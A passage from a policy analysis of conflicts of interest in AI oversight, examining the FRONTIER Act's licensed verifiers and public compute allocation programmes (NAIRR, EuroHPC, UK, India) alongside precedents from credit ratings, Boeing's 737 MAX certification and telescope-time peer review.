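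A developer must pass both financial tests to enter a tier. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything. Such a company would fall into the lowest tier, because even the "large developer" tier requires more than $50 million in revenue. It would publish reports on its models, but the bill would not require anyone outside the company to check its safety work. King would let a developer qualify for a tier by passing either test.

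The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but never lower them. King objects that better algorithms may produce equally dangerous models with less computation. Under the one-way rule, a developer that successfully lobbied officials to change a threshold could only shrink the group the law covers.

### How the Commerce Department would license verifiers

The bill calls the licensed organisations independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe and check corrections, which subcontractors it would use and what qualifications its staff had.

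Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". King describes the requirement as independence from the client, but the bill's wording is stricter. A firm that verified OpenAI's work while consulting for Google would hardly be independent of the industry, even if it were independent of OpenAI.

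But the bill doesn't define independence. It requires the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest and funding-transparency rules, under which verifiers would report their sources of funding and revenue and audit their own staff and leaders. The Under Secretary would therefore decide whether a verifier could employ someone who still owned shares in a developer. The bill also provides for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences, but it doesn't require their members to be independent. Unless the regulations or general federal ethics rules prevented it, a developer's employee could help decide who was fit to inspect developers.

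Verifiers would have a lot of discretion. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree widely about the benefits of a model that nobody has used yet, so a verifier could usually favor a client without writing anything false.

### Who pays a verifier and how it could lose its licence

Each very large developer would choose its own verifier. The annual compliance audit only checks whether a developer followed its own framework. For that audit, the bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the payment, or its size, depend on the result. The bill has no matching clause for the verifier's fee, although the verifier makes the harder and more important judgement. The Under Secretary could add one by regulation.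 The bill also does not stop a developer from replacing a verifier after a critical report.

The main protection against a lenient verifier is the threat to its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on finding that:

- the verifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the verifier has departed from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change has compromised its independence from the AI industry;
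- models it verified do not meet the standard for acceptable risk;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has failed to carry out its duties under the bill's section on verification.

Under an exception to the fourth ground, a verifier keeps its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and the failure happened because the developer didn't make them. This rule is clever because it makes reporting problems the safest course for the verifier. Fathom, a nonprofit that has long promoted independent verification, praises the bill for letting competing verifiers improve their methods while allowing the government to remove those whose work fails.

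The threat works only if somebody discovers the failure. A catastrophe may never happen, or may happen years after a lenient report, but a verifier can lose a client within months. The courts would add little pressure, because the bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophic harm unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

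Some of the reporting rules do help keep verifiers independent of developers. At least every six months, a verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over the text first. Google's plan for FARO, by contrast, would let the audited company respond before the auditor finished the report. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

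Only the Commerce Secretary could stop a release, by finding an imminent catastrophic risk; a bad report would not be enough by itself. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. A verifier that saw such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground, which would make it harder to repeat the improvised measures of June. Fathom wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

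### The bill's status

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). No committee vote on the FRONTIER Act had been reported by early December.

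The sponsors may also be starting to disagree. The July text would bar states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but on November 19 Trahan published a summary of a rewritten version that would allow stricter state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full new text had not appeared by November 29. The clauses on verifiers could therefore still change.

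The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

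### Amodei's agency and the EU's scientific panel

Dario Amodei's June 2026 proposal would give officials more power than the FRONTIER Act would, because an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could block a model's release. An aircraft maker has to satisfy the FAA that a new design meets its safety standards before airlines can fly it. An AI agency that worked the same way would put the burden of proof on the developer, while the FRONTIER Act puts it on a government that wants to stop a model.

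Officials would make the decision, so a developer would not vote on its own model or a competitor's. Amodei's company, Anthropic, could afford certification more easily than a startup, but the agency could also block Anthropic's models.

The European Union has already passed rules that keep developers off an advisory body, the scientific panel under the EU AI Act. The panel can alert the Commission's AI Office to dangerous general-purpose models, advise on which models pose systemic risks and help with evaluations, but the Commission makes any enforcement decision. Under Article 68, experts on the panel must show "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". Each expert must publish a declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts of interest.

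The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wants to eliminate conflicts of interest rather than manage them. In ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argue that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. They quote David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." If too few experts without conflicts applied, the ICCL would keep those with conflicts off the scientific panel and put them on the Act's separate advisory forum.

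Their letter quotes the words "actively manage" but omits "and prevent", which makes the Act look less strict than it is. The letter's legal argument is stronger. In March 2024, doubts about the impartiality of an expert consulted by the European Medicines Agency led the EU's highest court to overturn a refusal to authorise a medicine. A developer could challenge a decision about its model in the same way, so the Commission could lose a case even over a tie that influenced nobody.

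The ICCL is less convincing on whether there are enough impartial experts. Its letter cites a US official's remark that truly neutral academics are increasingly rare, then assures the Commission that recruiting an impartial panel won't be difficult. Both could be true if Europe's publicly funded researchers have far fewer ties to industry, but the letter gives no figures. Many experts would qualify if only developers' current employees counted as having ties, but far fewer would if the definition included everyone who had ever accepted a research grant or free computing from a developer.

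### What happened when issuers paid for credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies show how a company can influence a judgement without sitting on the body that makes it. Agencies such as Moody's grade bonds by the risk that the borrower will not repay. They once sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Those companies did not sit on the committees that set the ratings, but they could choose which agency to hire.

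Before the 2008 financial crisis, this choice mattered most for securities built from home loans. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and divide the income into slices, with losses falling on the lowest slices first. The more of the pool an agency rated triple-A, the more the bank could sell at a high price. The bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous one, a practice known as ratings shopping. A strict agency lost the fee, and the public never saw the rating it would have given.

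The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's revenue from rating such structured products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, 83 percent were later downgraded. A Senate investigation, also in 2011, looked only at securities built from subprime loans, which are made to riskier borrowers. It found that more than 90 percent of their triple-A ratings from 2006 and 2007 had fallen to junk, or speculative grade.

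These figures show how wrong the ratings were, but they don't show that the fees were to blame. The agencies also had poor data on new kinds of mortgage, and many people who earned nothing from ratings failed to foresee the fall in house prices. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) provides better evidence. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. The paper compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds before and after 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose to the level of Moody's, and they rose only for bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit. The comparison covers one change at one agency, but it separates the effect of the fee from general optimism much better than the downgrades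 do.

The FRONTIER Act would reproduce part of this arrangement. King argues that competition would reward good verifiers, because no developer wants one that is known to be slow or incompetent, or that charges more. That competition would push verifiers to be quick and cheap, but it would give them no reason to be strict. Rating agencies also had reputations to protect. The threat of losing the licence is meant to give verifiers a reason to be strict, and King expects the Commerce Department to punish biased work.

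AI verifiers might depend even more on each client, because they would have so few. Suppose six developers each pay $20 million a year and four verifiers share the work. A verifier with two clients would lose half its income if one left. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that lawmakers in Utah are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors.

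One solution is to let developers pay for oversight without choosing who does it. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would have assigned rating agencies to new structured securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and regulators never set up the board. A similar system has experimental evidence behind it in another field. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories continued to choose and pay their pollution auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a sample of their readings repeated.

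The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited later polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the fee. A chimney smoke reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about catastrophic risk. Even so, Congress could copy the main features by charging very large developers a levy and letting the Under Secretary assign their verifiers.

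### How Boeing employees came to certify the 737 MAX

A public agency pays its own inspectors, which removes the problem of the fee, but it may not have enough of them. The FAA, which Amodei takes as his model, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its work. Under its Organization Designation Authorization system, a company such as Boeing runs a unit whose members check designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them and manages their careers, but they are supposed to represent the government in this role.

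Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, software known as MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had eventually delegated 79 of the model's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

After an inquiry, the House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had called the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test. The committee also described several cases in which employees authorised to act for the FAA failed to alert it to possible safety problems.

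A whistleblower gave the committee a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees authorised to act for the government. Of those who answered, 39 percent said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions across all of Boeing's programmes, so it can't show that pressure caused either crash.

Delegation was only part of the failure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's engineers at Boeing's urging. A manufacturer with no seat at the agency and no delegated power could have secured the same decisions by persuading senior officials who wanted to keep the industry on schedule.

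Congress reformed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person who acts on its behalf, and it assigns its own safety advisers to work with them. Supervisors who interfere with the work of these delegates risk civil penalties. FAA staff may no longer earn bonuses for meeting a manufacturer's schedule. The Act kept delegation. In 2019, the agency's acting head had told Congress that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

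The Act also required experts to review Boeing's delegated unit. They reported in February 2024 that a reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them, since managers could still influence salaries and decide who would be furloughed first. The reform was a limited success because the people making safety findings for the government still depended on Boeing for their pay.

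Like the FAA, an AI agency would be tempted to delegate because the developer already has the computing power, the test systems and the staff who understand the model. If the agency asked the developer to run the tests and then reviewed its report, the developer's employees would in practice make many of the findings. The agency could protect itself by choosing the tests and repeating a sample of them, but only if it had enough computing power and specialists.

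Employees also need a safe way to report pressure. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially. However, a manager telling a tester to soften a report would not count as such an incident, and the bill does not protect the tester from dismissal.

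### Evaluators who come from developers or need their permission

Even a verifier with guaranteed funding has to recruit people who understand frontier models, many of whom have worked for a developer. King hopes the FRONTIER Act will attract engineers who used to work at major AI companies. Existing evaluators already draw on former developer staff. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

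A former employee may be the best person to notice what a developer has left out of a report. But they may also own shares in the company, have friends there or want to go back. Research on US drug advisers links some financial ties to more favourable votes. Shares are probably the easiest tie to deal with, since a verifier can require staff to sell them, or keep those who can't off work involving that company. Banning staff from returning to a developer for a year or two would reduce the incentive to favour a possible future employer, but it would also make recruitment harder. King mentions other sources of staff, including the insurance industry and government AI safety institutes. A mixed team would be less likely to share one company's assumptions.

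Access is the harder problem because developers control their unreleased models and training records, so they can reward an evaluator they like with early access and give a critic less time or none. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. When it published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required the right to review and approve the text. METR was right to disclose this condition. Readers could not know what it would have published otherwise, although that doesn't mean OpenAI changed the findings.

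In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that good-faith safety researchers who test models without an agreement could face account suspension or legal action under companies' terms of service. They proposed that companies promise not to punish such research, and that independent reviewers help decide who receives protected access. These promises would be voluntary and would not give researchers access to unreleased models.

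The FRONTIER Act would legally require a very large developer to give its verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A developer could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to describe any material limit on access in its report. This is the best response to the problem, because a developer could no longer lawfully shut out a critic it had hired.

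However, the duty would cover only the verifier the developer had chosen, and that verifier might not complain about a missing document if it wanted to keep its contract. Academics and nonprofit evaluators would still need permission. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, the government's testing centre, which could supply shared methods. An earlier draft of the legislation would have authorised $100 million a year for it. With that money and its own right of access, CAISI could repeat some of the verifiers' tests, and it would have no client to lose if the results were bad.

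## Who allocates public computing power for AI

Bodies to license AI models have only been proposed, but governments already allocate computing power. In the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and India, researchers and small companies can apply for time on chips that a government has bought or subsidised, or that a company has offered for free. AI developers rarely have a vote in these programmes. Developers, chip makers and cloud companies have more influence as donors, suppliers and advisers.

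### From application to award at NAIRR

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR connects researchers with machines at universities and federal laboratories, and with credits, models and software from companies. It has no central supercomputer.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Michael, Middelkoop and Hart, 2026) explains how teams apply for computing resources. A team can submit a proposal of under three pages at any time of year, with a calculation of the computing it needs. Reviews take place about once a month, with at least two reviewers judging each proposal on its fit with NAIRR's focus areas, the feasibility of the method, the team's experience and the size of the request. A matching committee then pairs successful projects with machines or services, and can allocate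 a different amount from the one requested. The team hears the result within three months. It must use the allocation within a year and make its research products openly available.

Only federal agencies sit on the steering committee and in the programme office, according to NAIRR Pilot. The office writes the policies on allocations and on what private partners may do. Companies take part when projects are matched with resources, because the committee that does the matching includes a representative of every resource provider. In January 2026 the providers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The application guide doesn't specify whether a provider can refuse a project that the reviewers have approved.

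Suppose a university team wants to test whether OpenAI's models help people carry out cyberattacks. To get free credits from OpenAI, the team would have to describe the test in a proposal that the company's representative could read. OpenAI might then learn months in advance what the team planned to look for. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask for their proposals to be hidden from the private partners. This protection is sensible, but it doesn't help anyone who needs access to a company's model. Neither the guide nor the pilot's governance description includes a rule on when a company's representative must leave the discussion.

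Companies also helped to design NAIRR. Congress required the task force that planned it to have four members each from government, universities and private organisations. One member was Andrew Moore, then a vice president at Google Cloud, which could expect to gain if researchers used commercial clouds. In 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups critical of the technology industry, warned that NAIRR could deepen researchers' dependence on the largest companies.

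### How donors can steer a programme without a vote

NSF has invested $30 million in the NAIRR pilot and industry has contributed another $80 million in kind, according to UIDP, a network of universities and companies. These figures probably overstate the donors' share, because NAIRR also relies on supercomputers that NSF had already paid for, and free credits cost a company less than their listed price. Even so, NAIRR would have much less commercial cloud time and model access to offer without the donors.

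NSF lists what each partner promised during the pilot, and Microsoft adds terms of its own:

| Donor | Gift | Purpose or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of cloud computing | The computing comes with Nvidia's own AI software |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud | For the larger machines, preference for projects that can start at once and keep the chips fully busy |
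| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for model access | Research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for 10 researchers | Projects related to climate change |

Anthropic's gift was set aside for climate research before reviewers had read any proposals. They could help choose the ten researchers, but they couldn't give the access to a team studying whether Claude misleads its users. Microsoft's condition has a good practical purpose, which is to avoid leaving chips idle. But it favours teams with experienced engineers and working code over teams new to large-scale computing, which a public programme might most want to help.

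Donors can also choose projects more directly through what NAIRR calls deep partnerships. The University of Central Florida's announcement *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025) describes Microsoft's plan to support up to three projects with as much as $3.5 million in credits each. Microsoft welcomed all proposals but was particularly interested in drug discovery, new materials and chip design. The teams would also get access to Microsoft Discovery, the company's research software. The total is uncertain, because AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* gives the same $3.5 million without the word "each". Microsoft may therefore have offered up to $10.5 million in total, or up to $3.5 million.

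The best defence of such conditions is that a gift adds to the supply. If Anthropic gives ten climate researchers access to Claude, no other applicant gets less computing power. The teams Microsoft supported also had to be ready to publish their results, so the public benefits too. The gifts still affect which research gets done, because scientists write proposals for the resources on offer. A lab that has built its software around one company's cloud may also stay with that company when the credits run out.

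OpenAI's gift is harder to judge. Independent research on AI safety needs money, and the company deserves some recognition for providing it. But some of the research will test OpenAI's own products, so the company shouldn't help decide which teams get the credits. NAIRR could let a donor name a broad subject and then have its own staff choose the projects, without showing the donor the proposals. For security, the donor would need to know who was using its service, but it could learn that after the award.

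A donor can also stop giving. In January 2026 Michael and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", without giving a reason. The reason may have been ordinary, such as credits running out. But officials whose programme depends on renewed gifts have an incentive to avoid offending the donor, even if nobody makes a threat.

NSF is now replacing the pilot's structure with a permanent one. Its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) offered up to $35 million over five years for an operations centre. Private partners would meet in a forum they organise themselves and give the centre individual feedback. NSF may also create an advisory board, but has not committed to one.

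NSF has announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Both run machines that NAIRR allocates, so they too have an interest in where projects go. The operations centre has a year from the award to propose how it will handle allocations. A rule on providers' conflicts of interest would fit naturally in that plan, which should come in 2027.

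### EuroHPC and the AI factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers and allocates the EU's share of time on them. It had selected 19 AI factories by March 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). Each offers computing power and support to companies and scientists, and EuroHPC expects the largest to have about 25,000 advanced AI processors.

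EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* describes a board with one representative from the European Commission and one from each participating country. EuroHPC's presentations add three private members, which are industry associations for supercomputing, for data and AI, and for quantum technology. However, the board's current list names only public representatives. The associations have more say over the advice the board receives. They appoint six of the 12 members of a group that advises on research and innovation, according to the supercomputing association, ETP4HPC. Each association fills its own seats in the group when they fall vacant.

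In an earlier term, ETP4HPC's members of the group included an employee of ParTec, a supercomputer company. Its observers included staff of Bull, which builds supercomputers, and of the chip designer SiPearl. A separate group advises on buying and running supercomputers and AI factories. EuroHPC JU (2026) named that group's chair and vice-chairs in June, and they come from computing centres in the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Scotland. Suppliers and computing centres can gain from these groups' advice on what to buy and where to put it, but the groups don't decide which applicants get computing time.

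The Access Resource Committee helps to prepare calls for proposals, assign experts to applications, rank proposals and allocate the EU's share of computing time. Its bureau has 20 seats, including two for industry and two for AI specialists. Members are supposed to act independently, not on behalf of their employers.

#### How a company applies to an AI factory

Small companies can apply to EuroHPC for free computing time through three routes, depending on how much they need. It reserves up to 30 percent of its computing time for this industrial track and up to 25 percent for AI in science, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025).

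- "Playground" is for beginners and small requests. EuroHPC takes applications in order of arrival and decides within two working days.
- "Fast Lane" offers up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months, with approval within four working days. A GPU is the type of chip most used for AI, and a GPU hour is the use of one for an hour.
- "Large Scale" is for requests above 50,000 GPU hours, for up to a year. A panel of experts compares the applications after each deadline.

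The first two routes leave little room for a conflict of interest because nobody ranks the applicants. An official who worked for a competitor could wrongly declare an application ineligible, but couldn't mark it down for being less exciting than another. But a weak project can get computing time because its application came first. That matters less when the amounts are small, and 50,000 GPU hours over three months would keep only about 23 chips busy. A run on 10,000 chips for 90 days would use 432 times as much.

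The Large Scale panel does make comparative judgements, so its conflict-of-interest rules matter most. In its published rules for staff, EuroHPC acknowledges that in a public-private partnership "public and private interests are intertwined" (EuroHPC JU, 2022), but those rules don't cover outside panellists. The Commission's proposal for EuroHPC's current founding law, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569*, took its definition of a conflict of interest from the EU's general financial rules. That definition includes national ties as well as economic ones, which is useful in a body whose members represent countries competing for machines.

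### The gigafactories

EuroHPC's next project is much larger and gives private companies a bigger role. On July 30, 2026, it invited consortia to build up to seven AI gigafactories, each with at least 75,000 or 100,000 advanced chips when complete. EuroHPC extended the deadline in November, and its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists closing dates of December 3, 2026 and February 4, 2027. As of early December, it had not announced any winners.

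Public money would cover up to a third of the cost of the computing equipment, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of preliminary slides. In the first phase, the EU would pay €100 million towards each of four medium-sized sites and €200 million towards each of three large ones, or €1 billion in all, and member states would match it. The slides also include another €4 billion from the EU for expansion, again with matching funds. These sums add up to the €10 billion of public funding that european.cloud (2026) reports. But only about €1 billion of the EU money is firm, according to *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) by the digital policy group Open Future. The rest of the EU's share depends on its next long-term budget.

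EuroHPC and the member states would first decide who builds a gigafactory and later who uses the public share of it. The Governing Board chooses the consortia with the help of independent experts and a financial institution. EuroHPC JU has said that member states will have no role in the evaluation or selection, yet they hold most of the seats on the board that approves the results. Both can be true only if the board largely accepts the experts' ranking. A country that has promised money for a site on its territory has a reason to want a different ranking.

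Once a gigafactory is running, each member state will allocate the capacity it has bought, so the quality of conflict-of-interest rules could vary by country. Representatives of the Commission and the paying countries would oversee each site, but the private partners would control most of the capacity. According to EuroHPC JU, they could sell it only to users from countries that the tender rules treat as like-minded. A site with users around the world would have to screen them rigorously for security, and EuroHPC would have to approve in advance any access from a high-risk country.

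Under the preliminary slides, technology suppliers and cloud companies could join a consortium as long as an EU-controlled organisation leads it. Consortia could also sign up international hyperscalers (very large cloud companies) as anchor customers. A cloud company that trains its own models could learn from a competitor's booking that a big training run was coming. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with the chip makers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help secure supplies, european.cloud reports. The letters don't give the chip makers a seat, although consortia depend on a supply of chips.

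European developers have lobbied over who should take part. In March 2026 the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, wrote to the board about *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026). It supported the gigafactories because they could keep European businesses from relying solely on foreign technology. Its members would benefit from rules that kept American competitors out, but the public might also have good reasons to want European control.

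### Britain and India

The UK's AI Research Resource began with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government pays for the programme, two universities host the machines, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, runs calls for applications. The government has also promised its AI Security Institute priority access. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Isambard-AI with Nvidia chips, and Dell and Intel supplied Dawn, but supplying a machine doesn't give a company a vote on who uses it.

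Under UKRI's general rules for reviewers, set out in its *Declaration of interests*, a conflict exists when another role impairs a person's judgement, could impair it, or appears to impair it. If UKRI applies this standard to the AI Research Resource, a professor who consults for a developer would have to declare the tie before judging that developer's application, even if the professor intended to judge it fairly.

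The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended instead that programme directors with a lot of autonomy direct computing power to important projects, much as managers at the US defence research agency DARPA choose what to fund. A director could back an unusual project that a cautious panel would reject. But a director's shares or friendships would matter more than those of one reviewer on a panel of ten, so directors would need stricter rules on financial ties than ordinary reviewers do.

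India rents most of its public computing power from companies. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, cloud companies bid to supply chips, and the government pays up to 40 percent of an approved user's bill. By May 2025 the government had arranged access to more than 34,000 GPUs. Because it pays its suppliers, it depends less on their goodwill than NAIRR does, and a supplier that wants the contract has to accept its terms.

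But the suppliers can still have conflicts of interest. Jio Platforms, one of the first suppliers, develops AI services itself, so it could be renting chips to a competitor. The awards can also be very large. In April 2025 the government chose the startup Sarvam AI to build an Indian language model and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. That is nearly 18 million GPU hours if Sarvam kept them all running, or about 360 times the limit of EuroHPC's Fast Lane. An award that large can determine which company leads a national market, so India has even more reason than NAIRR to publish who judged the applications and what ties they had.

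### Little evidence on how the boards behave

NSF reports that NAIRR has supported more than 800 research projects, and NAIRR publishes the names of the lead researchers. These records cover only successful applicants, so they can't be used to check whether a donor turned down its critics. That would require a list of the projects that reviewers approved but the matching committee did not place. The European Court of Auditors examines EuroHPC's accounts every year, but the accounts could be in order even if a panel treated two competing startups differently.

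The behaviour of these boards therefore appears largely unmeasured. NAIRR could change that with little effort by publishing how many approved projects each provider received, how many it declined, and why. Astronomers, who review one another's requests for telescope time, have studied their own system much more closely.

### Most frontier compute is in private hands

Even a perfectly fair public board would control only a small part of the computing power used for AI. The federally supported machines that Michael and colleagues list have a total of 1,360 chips of Nvidia's H100 generation. NAIRR also has older and more specialised chips, and it shares some of its machines with other programmes. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 H100s, about 74 times as many, and soon doubled the number.

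Europe's gigafactories would match the original Memphis site in size but open several years later. If EuroHPC chooses the winners in the first half of 2027 and they take the full 18 months allowed for setup, the first phase will open in late 2028 or later, with 25,000 to 40,000 chips per site.

Companies make most of the important allocation decisions, and they don't have to publish their reasons. When H100s were scarce in 2023, Nvidia decided how many each cloud company received while owning shares in one of them, CoreWeave. Developers then divide their chips between products and research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to a team working on how to control highly capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to that amount. A public board would at least have had to record such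 a promise and explain why it didn't keep it.

### Proposals to steer AI by allocating compute

Some researchers want governments to use compute to influence the direction of AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues discuss four ways to do this:

- give more compute to beneficial work, such as safety research or defences against misuse;
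- spread it more widely between countries, or from large companies to universities and small firms;
- change the pace of AI progress by increasing or limiting the compute available;
- pool it in a joint project run by several countries.

NAIRR and the AI factories already do the second on a small scale, and some of the first. A developer on the board could distort either. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a developer could honestly describe much of its commercial work as safety research. The board would need a narrow definition of safety research, written by people with no stake in the answer.

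Limiting the pace of AI progress would require power over private data centres, which none of the four public programmes has. It would also make a developer's seat on the board more consequential, because developers would be voting on the growth of their own industry. One safeguard would be to have independent experts set the total amount of compute, and then have a board that included developers advise on how to divide it. US fishery law similarly has scientists cap the catch before councils share it out.

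Sastry and colleagues also consider technical controls that would allow a very large training run only if several parties agreed. If one of those parties were a competing developer, it could veto its rival's next model. A government agency or an independent body would be a much better choice.

They caution that some of the techniques need fundamental research before anyone could use them, and that badly designed controls could invade privacy, harm the economy or concentrate power. They would exempt small-scale computing.

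Several of them, including Sastry, worked at OpenAI, according to the author list. It is hard to say whether that tie would have led them to favor or oppose limits on compute. A limit would have restricted OpenAI's own training runs, but it could also have stopped a newcomer from catching up.

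## Telescope time allocated by the astronomers who apply for it

Astronomers compete for telescope time much as researchers compete for public computing power. The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a group of radio dishes in Chile, receives about 1,600 proposals a year. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) reports that demand for observing time is more than seven times the supply. The people best able to judge a proposal usually want time on the same dishes, so a reviewer can gain when a competitor's proposal is rejected.

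### How panels handle conflicts of interest

Most observatories have traditionally let a panel of astronomers decide who gets telescope time. The panel ranks the proposals and awards time from the top of the list until no time is left, as *How to access astronomical observation facilities* (2026) describes. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) reports that at the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs telescopes in Chile, 13 panels of six members handled about 900 proposals every six months. Three members graded each proposal at home. The panels dropped the weakest 30 percent, then met to discuss and regrade the rest.

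ESO's software checks institutional ties when it distributes proposals, which keeps members from being assigned their own proposals or those of colleagues at the same institution. Rivals are harder to identify, so members have to declare scientific conflicts themselves. The form for a later ESO trial listed two grounds for recusal, a close relationship with the team or being "a direct competitor to this proposal". At the meeting, only members without a conflict grade a proposal. The US National Radio Astronomy Observatory has a similar rule, according to *Gender-Related Systematics in the NRAO and ALMA Proposal Review Processes* (2016).

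These rules work for close ties if members are honest about their rivals. They do less when a member has applied in the same round, because that member has a weaker conflict with every other proposal and cannot withdraw from judging them all.

### Merrifield and Saari's design

Workload, more than bias, led astronomers to look for an alternative. Michael Merrifield, an ESO panel member, had 113 proposals to assess in three weeks. With the mathematician Donald Saari, he designed what astronomers now call distributed peer review, in which every applicant has to review some of the competition. Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, set out seven steps:

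1. Each applicant submits a proposal and names its subfield.
2. The observatory sends each applicant a set of other people's proposals from that subfield.
3. Applicants declare any personal or institutional conflict and receive a replacement.
4. They rank the set in the order they think the community would choose, whatever their own preferences.
5. Anyone who misses the deadline for the rankings loses their own proposal.
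6. The observatory combines the rankings into a single list.
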